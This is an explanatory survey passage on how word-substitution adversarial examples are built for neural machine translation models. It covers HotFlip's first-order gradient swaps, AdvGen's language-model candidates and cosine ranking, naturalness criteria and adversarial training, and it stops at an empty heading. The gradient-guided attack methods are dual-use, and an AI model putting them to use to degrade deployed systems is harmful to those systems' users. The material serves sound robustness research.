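# Word-substitution adversarial examples for neural machine translation: how they are made, how natural they are and whether they help training

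## Translation models, adversarial examples and what counts as natural

Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on sentences paired with human translations. Such systems handle ordinary text well, but small edits to a sentence can cause errors. To make a word-substitution adversarial example, researchers replace a few words in a sentence, guided by the model's own measure of error, until the model translates it badly. The replacements should leave the sentence's meaning unchanged. Researchers use these examples to find a model's weaknesses, and also add them to the training data in the hope of removing those weaknesses.

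Machine translation systems in everyday use do fail over tiny differences in their input. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, recall a wrongful arrest that followed when Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", having confused two words one character apart. Deliberate substitutions are harder to judge, because a replacement that disrupts the model's translation may also make the sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning. If the meaning changes, a good model should produce a different translation.

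### From source sentence to translation loss

Most neural translators have an encoder, which turns the source sentence into a series of vectors, and a decoder, which uses those vectors and the text it has already written to produce the translation one subword at a time. Subwords are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the form of this design that much of the work on word substitution uses. The paper's English-German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 subwords. The network represents each subword by a vector called an embedding, which is 512 numbers long in the paper's base model. At every step the decoder gives a probability to each subword in the vocabulary, and training adjusts those probabilities.

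For a source sentence x and its human translation y, called the reference, the translation loss is the negative log probability that the model gives to the reference:

$$L(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x)$$

Suppose the reference is "Der Hund schläft", and the model gives its three words the probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.03 and the loss is about 3.5. If the last probability rises to 0.8, the loss falls to about 1.4. Training lowers the loss over millions of sentence pairs, whereas an attack raises it for one sentence.

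Each term in the sum depends on the earlier words of the reference, whatever the model itself would have written there. During training, the decoder therefore receives a copy of the reference shifted by one place, called the decoder input. It receives a start symbol, then "Der", then "Hund", while it learns to predict "Der", "Hund" and "schläft". Researchers call this teacher forcing. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain that it is hard to do without because an untrained model produces nearly random words, and learning from those is very slow. When they trained an image-captioning model only on its own previous words, its score on a word-overlap measure dropped from 28.8 to 11.2.

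A decoder trained on the true previous words has no reference to follow in use, so it has to continue from its own output. An early mistake can then lead it into word sequences unlike any in its training data. To address this, Bengio and colleagues replaced some of the true previous words with the model's own predictions, increasing the share as training went on, which raised the captioning score to 30.6. A control that used random words as the replacements scored 29.2, a gain of 0.4 over ordinary training. This is weak evidence from one captioning task, but it is an early hint that a training method can put wrong words into the decoder input without doing harm. The idea returns in AdvGen, which replaces words in both the source and the decoder input.

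### Raising the loss within a bound

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image classification. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they obtained by maximising the network's prediction error. In the translation case, with x′ for the altered source sentence, the search is

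$$\max_{x'}\; -\log P(y \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(x',x) \le \varepsilon$$

where R measures how far x′ has moved from x, and ε is the most movement allowed. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, the paper that introduced AdvGen, state the problem in essentially this form. Without the bound it is trivial, since any unrelated sentence would make the old reference improbable.

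Changes to an image are easy to bound by requiring that no pixel change by more than ε. The image's precision gives a principled value for ε. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences below 1/255 of the range, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier has no reason to react to smaller changes. Their attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, then moves each pixel up or down by ε according to the gradient's sign. An ε of 0.007, about the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, was enough to change a network's classification.

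The bound has to keep changes small enough that the right answer stays the same, but the changes don't have to be invisible. For handwritten digits, the same authors used a step of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which anyone can see, and justified it because people can still read the digits without difficulty.

An attack can change a pixel by 1/255 of its range, but it can only replace a word or leave it alone, and a reader can see the replacement. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, add that text has no standard distance comparable to pixel differences in images. Counting changed words is a poor substitute, because replacing "approved" with "endorsed" counts the same as replacing it with "rejected". Cheng and colleagues concede that R is difficult to define precisely. A paper on word substitution therefore has to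 choose some stand-in for R, and much of the disagreement about whether its sentences are natural is about that choice.

### Fluent, meaning-preserving, valid

"Natural" can refer to at least three properties of a substituted sentence. The sentence may be fluent, meaning that a native reader would find it grammatical and idiomatic, whatever it says. It may be meaning-preserving, so that it says the same thing as the original. Or it may form a valid pair with the old reference, meaning that the reference is still a correct translation of it. All three concern the altered source sentence, not how the model's translation of it reads. The invented pairs below show how a sentence can have one of these properties and lack another.

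| Original and substituted source | Old reference | Fluent | Same meaning | Valid pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained **heavily** all night. / It rained **weightily** all night. | Es regnete die ganze Nacht stark. (German) | no | yes | yes |
| The committee **approved** the plan. / The committee **rejected** the plan. | Der Ausschuss billigte den Plan. (German) | yes | no | no |
| **He** is tired. / **She** is tired. | Hän on väsynyt. (Finnish) | yes | no | yes |

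The Finnish row shows that validity depends on the target language as well as the source. Finnish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so the original reference translation is still correct when "he" is changed to "she" in the source, even though the meaning has changed. The German reference "Er ist müde" would be wrong after the same change.

Cheng and colleagues open their paper with a Chinese sentence about a handicapped man. A Transformer translates it correctly, but when they replace "he" with "she", the model produces "one of her handicapped people", which is wrong on any reading. A translation that begins with "he" is also wrong for the changed sentence, so a training method that keeps it as the reference teaches the model an error.

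Other attacks fail because the changed output is a correct translation of the changed source. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) examines attacks that try to force a chosen word into a translation. In one of its examples, the Chinese word for "sleeping" appears in the output because the attack inserted "sleeping" into the English source. Ebrahimi and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by rejecting any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary. If an edit changes the German "Nacht" (night) to "nackt" (nude), for example, it is unsurprising that a system translates it as "nude".

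Michel and colleagues proposed that an adversarial example should preserve meaning on the source side and destroy it on the target side, and many later papers start from this criterion. It rules out the "sleeping" case. It also usually ensures validity, since a sentence that means the same can usually keep its translation. As an exception, consider a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, which Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer. Much the same problem arises when a translator has to match the register of the original. The criterion doesn't test fluency, so "weightily" passes.

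Morris and colleagues, who worked mainly on text classifiers, list grammar and meaning as separate constraints, along with limits on how many characters may differ and a requirement that readers not suspect tampering. Their example of a sentence that fails this last requirement is "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?", which is grammatical and keeps Shakespeare's meaning, but which readers would suspect had been altered.

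*Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (2022) objects to the requirement that adversarial examples preserve meaning, because it forces researchers to keep their edits as small as possible and so excludes a large part of the sentences on which a translation model might fail. The objection has some force when the goal is to find failures, since one can always judge the new translation against the new sentence. It is much weaker when the new sentence is used for training with the old reference translation, which must still be correct for the new sentence.

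### Attacks, adversarial training and scores

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients from them, and black-box if not. A black-box attacker may still be able to send sentences to the model and read the translations, but has to choose edits by rule of thumb or at random. Gradients may not be a large advantage when the aim is only to spoil the translation. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests on German, swapping adjacent letters at random did slightly more damage than using the gradient to choose the swaps. Their white-box attacks were clearly stronger when the goal was specific, such as removing a particular word from the translation.

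Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples, usually together with the originals. Michel and colleagues write the combined loss as

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(x,y) + \alpha\,L(x',y)$$

with α setting the share of the altered sentence. The same y stands in both terms. Goodfellow and colleagues were frank about this feature in the image case, where they described the procedure as one that copies labels from nearby points. For a slightly altered picture of a 3 the copied label is safe. For a sentence in which "approved" has become "rejected" it is false, and the loss then pushes the model towards the false translation.

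Adversarial training worked on images. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier misread 89.4% of adversarial digits before adversarial training and 17.9% after it, and its error on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error on adversarial digits at 86% or more, so the direction of the change mattered. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) later combined attack and training in one formula. An inner search finds the allowed change that raises the loss most, and an outer search finds the parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. If the outer search succeeds, no allowed change can fool the model. This guarantee covers only the allowed changes, and researchers disagree about which changes to allow for words.

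The studies use two automatic scores, BLEU and chrF, both of which range from 0 to 100. BLEU (Papineni, 2002) measures the share of a translation's words and short word sequences that also occur in human reference translations, with a penalty for output that is too short. Matches must be exact. If the reference is "The kids were asleep" and the model writes "The children were sleeping", only "The" and "were" count, and no two-word sequence matches. chrF compares sequences of characters, so "sleeping" gets partial credit for sharing "sleep" with "asleep", while "children" gets almost none for "kids".

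Researchers also apply these scores to the source side, as an easily computed measure of how much a substitution has changed a sentence, but the scores' weaknesses are worse there. Replacing the verb in "She believed the witness" with "trusted" or with "disbelieved" gives the same BLEU score, since each edit changes one word in the same place. chrF gives "disbelieved" the higher score even though it reverses the meaning, because it contains every letter of "believed" in order.

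### Neighbouring methods and the two questions

Adversarial examples can also be made by adding noise to characters or embeddings instead of substituting words. Character noise, such as typing errors and swapped letters, usually leaves a misspelt sentence whose meaning a reader can still recover. Embedding noise can be made as small as one likes, so its size can be bounded as it is for images, but the resulting vectors no longer correspond to any sentence a person could read or type. Word substitution produces real words in a readable order, so it makes the most sense to judge this method on fluency and meaning. It is also the method that can most easily produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning.

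This raises the questions of whether the substituted sentences are natural, in any of the three senses, and whether they need to be if the purpose is to train a better translator. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that most ways of enlarging a training set imitate variation that will occur in use, whereas adversarial training relies on inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but are useful because they expose flaws in the model. On that view, an awkward sentence might still train a translator well, though it is harder to defend training on a sentence paired with the wrong reference translation.

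## How the translation loss chooses replacement words

The simplest way to find the most damaging replacement for a word is to try every word in the vocabulary, run the translation model on each altered sentence, and keep the word that gives the highest loss. With the 40,000-word vocabulary that Michel and colleagues used for their word-based models, a 20-word sentence has about 800,000 single replacements and about 300 billion pairs of replacements. An attacker might accept 800,000 model runs per sentence for a handful of sentences, but adversarial training needs new replacements for millions of sentences. Word-substitution methods therefore use the gradient to estimate how each replacement would change the loss.

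### Estimating the effect of a swap

The network works on embeddings, so its loss is a function of vectors. Swapping the word w for the word v moves one vector from e(w) to e(v) and leaves the others where they are. Suppose the vector travels there along a straight line, and let t be the fraction of the way it has covered. The loss along the line is

$$\varphi(t) = L\big(e(w) + t\,[e(v)-e(w)]\big)$$

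so φ(0) is the loss of the original sentence and φ(1) is the loss after the swap. The points in between belong to no word, but the network can still compute a loss for them. By the chain rule, the slope at the start of the line is [e(v) − e(w)] · g. Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding, taken at e(w), and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. If the slope stayed the same all the way to e(v), the loss would rise by exactly this amount. That assumption gives the first-order rule:

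$$L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}} \approx [e(v)-e(w)]\cdot g$$

The gradient doesn't depend on v, so one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the embeddings are enough for every candidate at every position. Scoring a swap then takes one dot product instead of a run of the whole network. At any one position, e(w) · g is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on e(v) · g. A single matrix multiplication can compute this for the whole vocabulary at every position. Michel and colleagues note that this takes no more computation than the step in which a translation model computes its scores for the next word.

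The rule comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who devised it for text classifiers that read one character at a time. They represent each character by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that character's place in the alphabet and zeros everywhere else. Changing a into b subtracts 1 in a's place and adds 1 in b's place, so the estimated change in the loss J is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

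This is the embedding formula in another notation. The network multiplies the one-hot vector by its embedding table to get an embedding, so the derivative is e(b) · g at b's entry and e(a) · g at a's entry.

HotFlip worked well on characters. It was tested on a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics, and it could change up to 10% of a story's characters. For more than 90% of the stories, it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with a confidence of 0.9. To reach a confidence of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Adversarial training with characters chosen by the same rule cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and the error on unaltered stories from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on noisy embeddings helped less, with an attack success rate of 87.43% and an error of 8.03%.

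The method found far fewer adversarial examples when it swapped words. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on film reviews, with constraints meant to preserve the meaning. The two words had to be the same part of speech, and their embeddings had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. The attack could not replace very common function words or swap one form of a word for another. Under these constraints it produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, from 2% of the test reviews that the classifier had judged correctly. One of them changed "good" to "terrific" in a scathing review. When only close substitutes were allowed, the gradient rarely led to a successful swap, at least against this classifier.

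Michel and colleagues carried the rule over to words in translation. Their attack looks for the position i and the word v that together maximise

$$[e(v)-e(w_i)]\cdot \nabla_{e(w_i)} L_{\text{adv}}$$

In this formula, Michel and colleagues replace the translation loss with the sum, over the words of the reference, of log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the reference word. If a swap lowers p from 0.9 to 0.8 for one word, their loss rises by 0.69 and the translation loss by 0.12. If p drops from 0.2 to 0.1, their loss rises by 0.12 and the translation loss by 0.69. Their attack therefore gains most from lowering the probability of words that the model was getting right, while an attack on the translation loss, such as AdvGen, gains most from making unlikely words even less likely.

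The first-order formula is still in use. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) credits it to HotFlip and uses it to alter a language model's written reasoning so that a second model trained on the text learns less from it. The procedure makes the swap with the highest estimated effect, then repeats the search to change more words.

### Dot product or cosine

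AdvGen starts from the same gradient but ranks the candidates differently. Cheng and colleagues replace the word x_i by

$$x_i' = \arg\max_{x}\; \cos\big(e(x)-e(x_i),\; g\big), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The cosine measures how closely the direction of the step from the old word to the new one matches that of the gradient, regardless of the step's length. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

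A two-dimensional example shows the difference. The original word has the embedding (1, 0), and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The three candidates are at different distances from the original.

| Candidate | Embedding | Step from the original | Distance | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near word | (1.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.20 | **0.89** |
| Far word | (0.5, 2.0) | (−0.5, 2.0) | 2.06 | **1.30** | 0.63 |
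| Middle word | (1.1, 1.0) | (0.1, 1.0) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The dot product selects the far word because the step to it is so long, even though that step points well away from the gradient. The cosine divides by the distance, so it selects the near word instead. At a given position, the dot product ranks words by how much the loss would rise over the whole step if the slope held, and the cosine ranks them by that rise per unit of distance.

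AdvGen's swap moves the whole distance from one word's embedding to another's, so the derivation supports the dot product, which takes that distance into account, rather than the cosine. Cheng and colleagues present the cosine rule as a greedy alternative to a search that they can't solve exactly, and they don't derive it from the change in loss. The rule is easier to justify for perturbations of a fixed length, such as those that *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) uses to train text classifiers. For each word, that method finds the 10 nearest words in the embedding space and takes a vector of length 1 towards each. It adds these vectors together, weighting each by how fast the loss rises along it. At the original embedding, the weights are proportional to AdvGen's cosines. The sum is a short step in the direction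 of several words at once, so it makes little difference how far away those words are.

The cosine doesn't favour near words either. If the example's vocabulary also had a word at (7, 8), the step to it would be (6, 8), which has length 10 and points exactly along the gradient. Its cosine would be 1, so AdvGen's rule would choose it over the near word.

An older attack also ignored distance. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a film-review classifier by choosing replacements whose embedding differences from the original word best matched the gradient's signs, entry by entry, regardless of size. In the example above, the near and middle words would tie because both steps have the same signs as the gradient, and the far word would rank below them. Changing about 9 words per review, in reviews that averaged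 71 words, reversed the classification of all 2,000 training reviews. Michel and colleagues also found that their attacks worked better when they reduced the gradient to its signs, but they kept the dot product, so a longer step still counts for more.

The cosine also discards the length of the gradient. If the gradient at one position is ten times as long as at another, an equal step along it raises the estimated loss ten times as much. The dot product accounts for this, so Michel and colleagues can choose the position and the word in one search. Cosines from different positions can't show which position is more sensitive. AdvGen draws the positions at random and uses the cosine only to choose a word for each.

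Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, keep some of the information about size. They too restrict perturbations to directions that lead to nearby words, but they then drop every perturbation below a certain length, so only a few words in a sentence change. In AdvGen, a preset ratio determines the number of changes, so a sentence on which the model is very stable gets as many replacements as an equally long one on which it is fragile.

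### Where the estimate fails

The first-order rule assumes that the slope stays the same from the original word to the new one. The largest part of the error usually comes from the next term in the expansion, ½ d · Hd. Here d is the step between the two words, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. This term grows with the square of the distance. The far word in the example is about nine times as far from the original as the near word, so if the curvature is the same, its error is 85 times as large.

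Suppose the loss curves downwards equally in every direction, with a second derivative of −1. The correction then subtracts half the squared distance from each estimated gain. The near word's gain falls from 0.20 to 0.175, the middle word's from 0.86 to 0.355, and the far word's from 1.30 to −0.825, so the word that looked most damaging would make the reference more probable. If the loss curved upwards instead, the far word would do more damage than estimated. Either way, the estimate is least reliable for distant words, which tend to have the highest dot-product scores.

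If the far word is removed from the candidate set, the dot product selects the middle word, which is the most damaging of the three under the assumed curvature. The cosine still selects the near word. Restricting the candidate set can therefore improve an attack as well as restrain it, if the excluded words are the ones for which the estimate is wrong. Michel and colleagues give this as one reason for limiting a version of their attack to a word's 10 nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Their other reason is that neighbours are more likely to be related in meaning.

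Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the estimate on character-level translation. They made the best estimated change to every word in a German test set, then compared the estimated rise in the loss with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree exactly, and the estimates varied less than the true values. They conclude that the estimate is good enough for ranking changes, which is all that an attack needs. But they measured character edits and summed the estimates over whole sentences, so the correlation doesn't show how well the rule ranks 10 candidate words for one position.

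More recent evidence on how distance affects the estimate comes from large language models. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) look for vocabulary entries that a model can't repeat when asked to. They use the first-order formula to estimate how uncertain each of the current entry's 32 nearest neighbours would make the model, then compute the exact uncertainty for the 8 with the highest estimates. When they widened the neighbourhood, the search generally found fewer faulty entries among its first 1,000 guesses, which they attribute to the estimate becoming less accurate. This result is expected from the mathematics, but the evidence is indirect because they counted successful guesses and didn't measure the estimate's error.

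Wu and colleagues' exact check of the best 8 candidates is a safeguard that takes little compute, but AdvGen picks the word with the highest cosine without first running the translation model on the altered sentence. It also doesn't limit the distance between the old and new words' embeddings, because its candidates are words that are likely in the context, and the embeddings of such words can be far apart.

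Changing several words at once adds another source of error. The gradient at each position is computed with the other words unchanged. Once one word is replaced, the gradients at the other positions change too, and a replacement that looked damaging may no longer be. A greedy search avoids this by recomputing the gradients after each swap before choosing the next. HotFlip's beam search also keeps several partly altered texts at each stage, because the best first change may not lead to the best combination.

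Each new round needs another forward and backward pass, so adversarial training usually makes several swaps from one set of gradients. In their translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues change every word in parallel and report that training takes three times as long as usual. Michel and colleagues make the three highest-scoring swaps at once, and their training takes less than twice as long. Both groups therefore train on weaker attacks than they could use in testing. In HotFlip, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues gave this as the main reason why so many attacks still succeeded against their adversarially trained classifier. AdvGen also uses one set of gradients for all the swaps within each sentence, but computes new gradients before it moves from the source to the decoder input.

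### AdvGen on the source sentence

Suppose for simplicity that each of the eight words in "The committee approved the plan on Friday evening" is a single subword. AdvGen first picks the positions to change uniformly at random. The number of positions is the sentence length times a replacement ratio. Cheng and colleagues used a ratio of 0.25 for Chinese-English, which gives two positions here, say those of "approved" and "Friday".

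AdvGen then gets candidates from a bidirectional language model, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Cheng and colleagues built theirs from two Transformers, one reading left to right and the other right to left, with a final layer that combines them. They trained it on the source half of the same sentence pairs, so the method needs no extra text. For the gap in "The committee … the plan on Friday evening", it might give high probabilities to "approved", "rejected", "adopted" and "discussed". AdvGen keeps the 10 most likely words and removes the original if it is among them.

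Finally, it computes the gradient of the translation loss at each chosen position and takes the candidate with the highest cosine. It makes all the replacements in parallel, using gradients and candidate lists computed for the original sentence. It therefore lists candidates for "approved" as if "Friday" were still there, and vice versa.

The language model makes the search practical, since the Chinese vocabulary in the experiments held 46,000 subwords. Cheng and colleagues also expect the model to keep the replacements close in meaning to the originals, and to stop the word representations from getting worse as replacements disturb the context. The claim about meaning is doubtful, because "rejected" fits the gap as well as "adopted" does, and a search for a higher loss may well favour "rejected".

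AdvGen's replacements may not always be adversarial, because it changes every position it has drawn, even when all the candidates have negative cosines and every swap is therefore estimated to lower the loss. If the gradients had no relation to the embeddings, all the candidates would have negative cosines about one time in ten, because the original word would be as likely as any of its competitors to have the highest e(v) · g. A trained model's gradients do have some relation to its embeddings, so this figure is only a rough guide.

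The number of dimensions also matters. In the 512 dimensions of the smaller Transformer, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine magnitude of about 0.04. The best of 10 unrelated candidates would probably have a cosine well under 0.1, far below the 0.89 of the two-dimensional example. This suggests that AdvGen's source sentences lie somewhere between random draws from a language model and the worst case that the search formula describes. They can still be useful in training, but they don't measure how badly the model can fail.

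### AdvGen in the decoder input

The decoder predicts each word from the words it has already produced, so one mistake caused by an altered source sentence can lead to others. Cheng and colleagues therefore run AdvGen a second time, on the decoder input, and call this the defence. This second run uses different candidates, positions and loss from the run on the source side.

AdvGen now uses the loss of the original reference given the altered source, −log P(y | x′). It computes the gradients of this loss with respect to the decoder's input embeddings to find which changes to the preceding target words would increase the loss most.

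The candidates come from an equal mix of two models:

$$Q(z) = 0.5\,P_{\text{lm}}(z \mid \text{target words on both sides}) + 0.5\,P_{\text{mt}}(z \mid \text{target words before it},\, x')$$

The language model gives higher probabilities to words that fit the target sentence, and the translation model gives higher probabilities to words that could translate the altered source. Suppose AdvGen changes "dog" to "puppy" in the source "The dog sleeps", and the reference is "Der Hund schläft". For the gap in "Der … schläft", the language model might give "Junge" (boy) a probability of 0.10 and "Welpe" (puppy) only 0.01. If the translation model gives "Junge" 0.01 and "Welpe" 0.15, "Welpe" ranks higher, with a mixed score of 0.08 against 0.055 for "Junge". As on the source side, AdvGen keeps the 10 most likely words and uses the cosine to choose among them.

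The positions are no longer equally likely. Cheng and colleagues want to change the target words that correspond to the changed source words, and they use the translation model's attention to find them. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much the decoder draws on each source word when it produces a target word. With M_ij for the weight between source word i and target word j, the probability of drawing position j is

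$$P(j) = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{changed}} M_{ij}}{\sum_{k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{changed}} M_{ik}}$$

Suppose AdvGen has changed two source words, and the target sentence has three words. One changed word has the attention weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the other has (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Adding them position by position gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing each sum by the total, 2.0, gives the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. AdvGen does not use the weights for unchanged source words, so a target word that depends mainly on those words is unlikely to change.

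The words that the decoder has to predict stay the same throughout. It would be easy to take the altered decoder input for a new translation of the altered source, but AdvGen never uses it as one. For "Der Hund schläft", training proceeds as follows if AdvGen replaces "Hund" in the decoder input by "Welpe":

| Step | Preceding words in ordinary training | Preceding words with AdvGen | Word to predict |
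|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | (start) | Der |
| 2 | (start) Der | (start) Der | Hund |
| 3 | (start) Der Hund | (start) Der **Welpe** | schläft |

At the third step, the decoder receives a history that differs from the reference but must still predict the next reference word. This trains it to recover from wrong earlier words. Bengio and colleagues' scheduled sampling does the same using the model's own predictions, while AdvGen uses likely words that it estimates will raise the loss.

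Replacing a word in the source can make the old reference false. A wrong word in the history does less harm, because the source hasn't changed and the next word of the reference is usually still correct. But in "Der Hund schläft, weil er müde ist" ("The dog sleeps because it is tired"), the pronoun "er" agrees with the masculine noun "Hund". If the history contains the feminine "Katze" (cat) instead, the grammatical continuation is "sie", but the training target is still "er". A decoder that learns from many such cases may rely more on the source and less on its own preceding words. This helps when those words are wrong, but could cause agreement errors when they are right.

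### The training objective and its cost

Each training pair now has two versions: the original (x, y) with its usual decoder input, and the altered source x′ with the altered decoder input z′. The altered version contributes what Cheng and colleagues call the robustness loss, which is the average over the training pairs of

$$-\log P(y \mid x', z')$$

The full objective adds four losses together:

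$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}^{\text{source}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}^{\text{target}}$$

The clean loss is the ordinary translation loss on the original pairs. The two remaining terms train the language models, one per language, that supply the candidate words. All four terms have the same weight, so the original and altered versions of a pair count equally.

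The language models share their word embeddings with the translation model, so their losses also affect the embeddings AdvGen uses to compute cosines. The language models can therefore influence the translator through these embeddings as well as through the candidate words they supply. Cheng and colleagues pretrain the language models, then continue to update them together with the translator.

AdvGen only produces training data. Gradients do not pass back through it, so an update can't lower the loss by making AdvGen choose easier replacements within that same update. The same sentence can still receive different replacements each time it comes up, because the positions are random and the translator and language models change during training.

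Cheng and colleagues chose the replacement ratios by grid search on validation data. For Chinese-English they used 0.25 for the source and 0.50 for the decoder input. In a sentence pair with 20 subwords on each side, AdvGen therefore replaces 5 in the source and 10 in the decoder input, presumably far more wrong words than a competent translator produces in use. For English-German, the larger of their two models used the same ratios, and the smaller one used 0.15 on both sides. *AdvAug* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by an overlapping team, used the same Chinese-English ratios, and 0.15 and 0.30 for English-French.

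These ratios are AdvGen's main explicit limit on how far an altered sentence may move from the original. Its search formula bounds the distance R by ε, but the algorithm never computes a distance between the two sentences. It relies on the language model to keep each replacement plausible and on the ratios to limit how many words are replaced. The ratios were chosen for translation quality on validation data, which does not ensure that the altered sentences keep their meaning.

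The paper reports that AdvGen's function for generating substitutions adds at most 20% to the running time of a standard Transformer. That figure excludes running the translator on the altered pair, computing the robustness loss, updating the translator and training two language models. AdvAug gives a better idea of the total. For every ordinary batch, it adds one batch of adversarial examples and one of mixed original sentences. Its training takes about 3.3 times as long as usual, even without the target language model, which was dropped to save time. The AdvAug paper estimates that the two extra batches take twice as long as ordinary training. AdvGen adds only one batch of altered pairs, so on that estimate it would roughly double the training time, before counting the language models and the search for replacements.

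## Why substituted sentences can be unnatural or change meaning

When Michel and colleagues let their attack use any word in the vocabulary, it changed the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") to "construisant faire cela ?", roughly "building do this?". The new sentence is ungrammatical and no longer means "Why do this?", so the original translation is no longer correct. The first-order rule does not penalize such swaps because neither the loss nor its gradient has a term for grammar or meaning.

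Searching for a high loss even favours changes of meaning. If "approved" becomes "adopted" in "The committee approved the plan", a good model still gives the old German reference a high probability, and the loss barely rises. If "approved" becomes "rejected", the reference is now wrong, so a good model gives it a low probability and the loss jumps. With a perfect model, only swaps that made the reference a bad translation would raise the loss a lot. Real models also fail on sentences whose meaning hasn't changed, and an attack is meant to find those failures. But the rarer they are, the larger the share of high-loss swaps that change the meaning. The candidate set therefore has to exclude such swaps.

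### Candidates that fit the context but not the meaning

One way to build a candidate set is to take a word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Embeddings tend to place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, even if their meanings differ. "Hot" and "cold" both describe soup, weather and water, and either "Monday" or "Tuesday" fits in most sentences about meetings. Training a translation model may separate such words somewhat, because they need different translations, but a word's nearest neighbours may still not be synonyms.

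When Michel and colleagues limited substitutions to a word's 10 nearest neighbours, their attack replaced "Pourquoi" ("why") with "interrogez", a form of the verb "to question". The words are related, but the sentence is still ungrammatical and loses the meaning "why". In another example, about building muscle "aussi rapidement" ("this fast"), the unrestricted attack changes "aussi" to "etc", which makes no sense, while the restricted attack changes it to "plsu", a misspelling of "plus" ("more"). A French reader could probably correct the misspelling, but would then read "faster" instead of "this fast".

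AdvGen instead takes its candidates from a language model, and this design loses meaning because the model has no access to the word it is replacing. "The meeting is on Monday" and "The meeting is on Tuesday" are identical without the weekday, so AdvGen has the same candidates for both, apart from the original word. A better language model would suggest more plausible weekdays, but it still couldn't identify the one the writer meant. The language model can therefore preserve meaning, as Cheng and colleagues expected it to, only where the context already determines that meaning.

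Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, counted how often such a model proposes a real synonym. They took English news stories that an earlier attack had altered, hid each altered word in the original text, and had BERT, a widely used language model, predict the 30 most likely words. On average, 0.08 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, or about one for every 12 hidden words. Another 0.36 were synonyms in a wrong sense and 0.06 were antonyms. Giving BERT the original word raised the average for right-sense synonyms only to 0.14. About 29 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word.

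Some of those 29 may still have been acceptable, because Chiang and Lee checked them against the dictionary WordNet and did not ask human readers. AdvGen differs in that it uses its own language models and takes only 10 words, but it hides the word in the same way, and nothing suggests that its smaller models, trained on less text, would find more synonyms.

*PAEG* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a successor to AdvGen that takes its candidates from BERT, contains an example of how this affects training. To explain which word of the decoder input to change, it alters "Cezanne loved drawing apples" to "Cezanne loved eating apples" and suggests replacing the German "malt" ("paints") in the decoder input with "isst" ("eats"). The altered sentence is fluent, but the reference that the model must learn to predict still describes Cézanne painting apples.

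### Clashes, fragments and broken phrases

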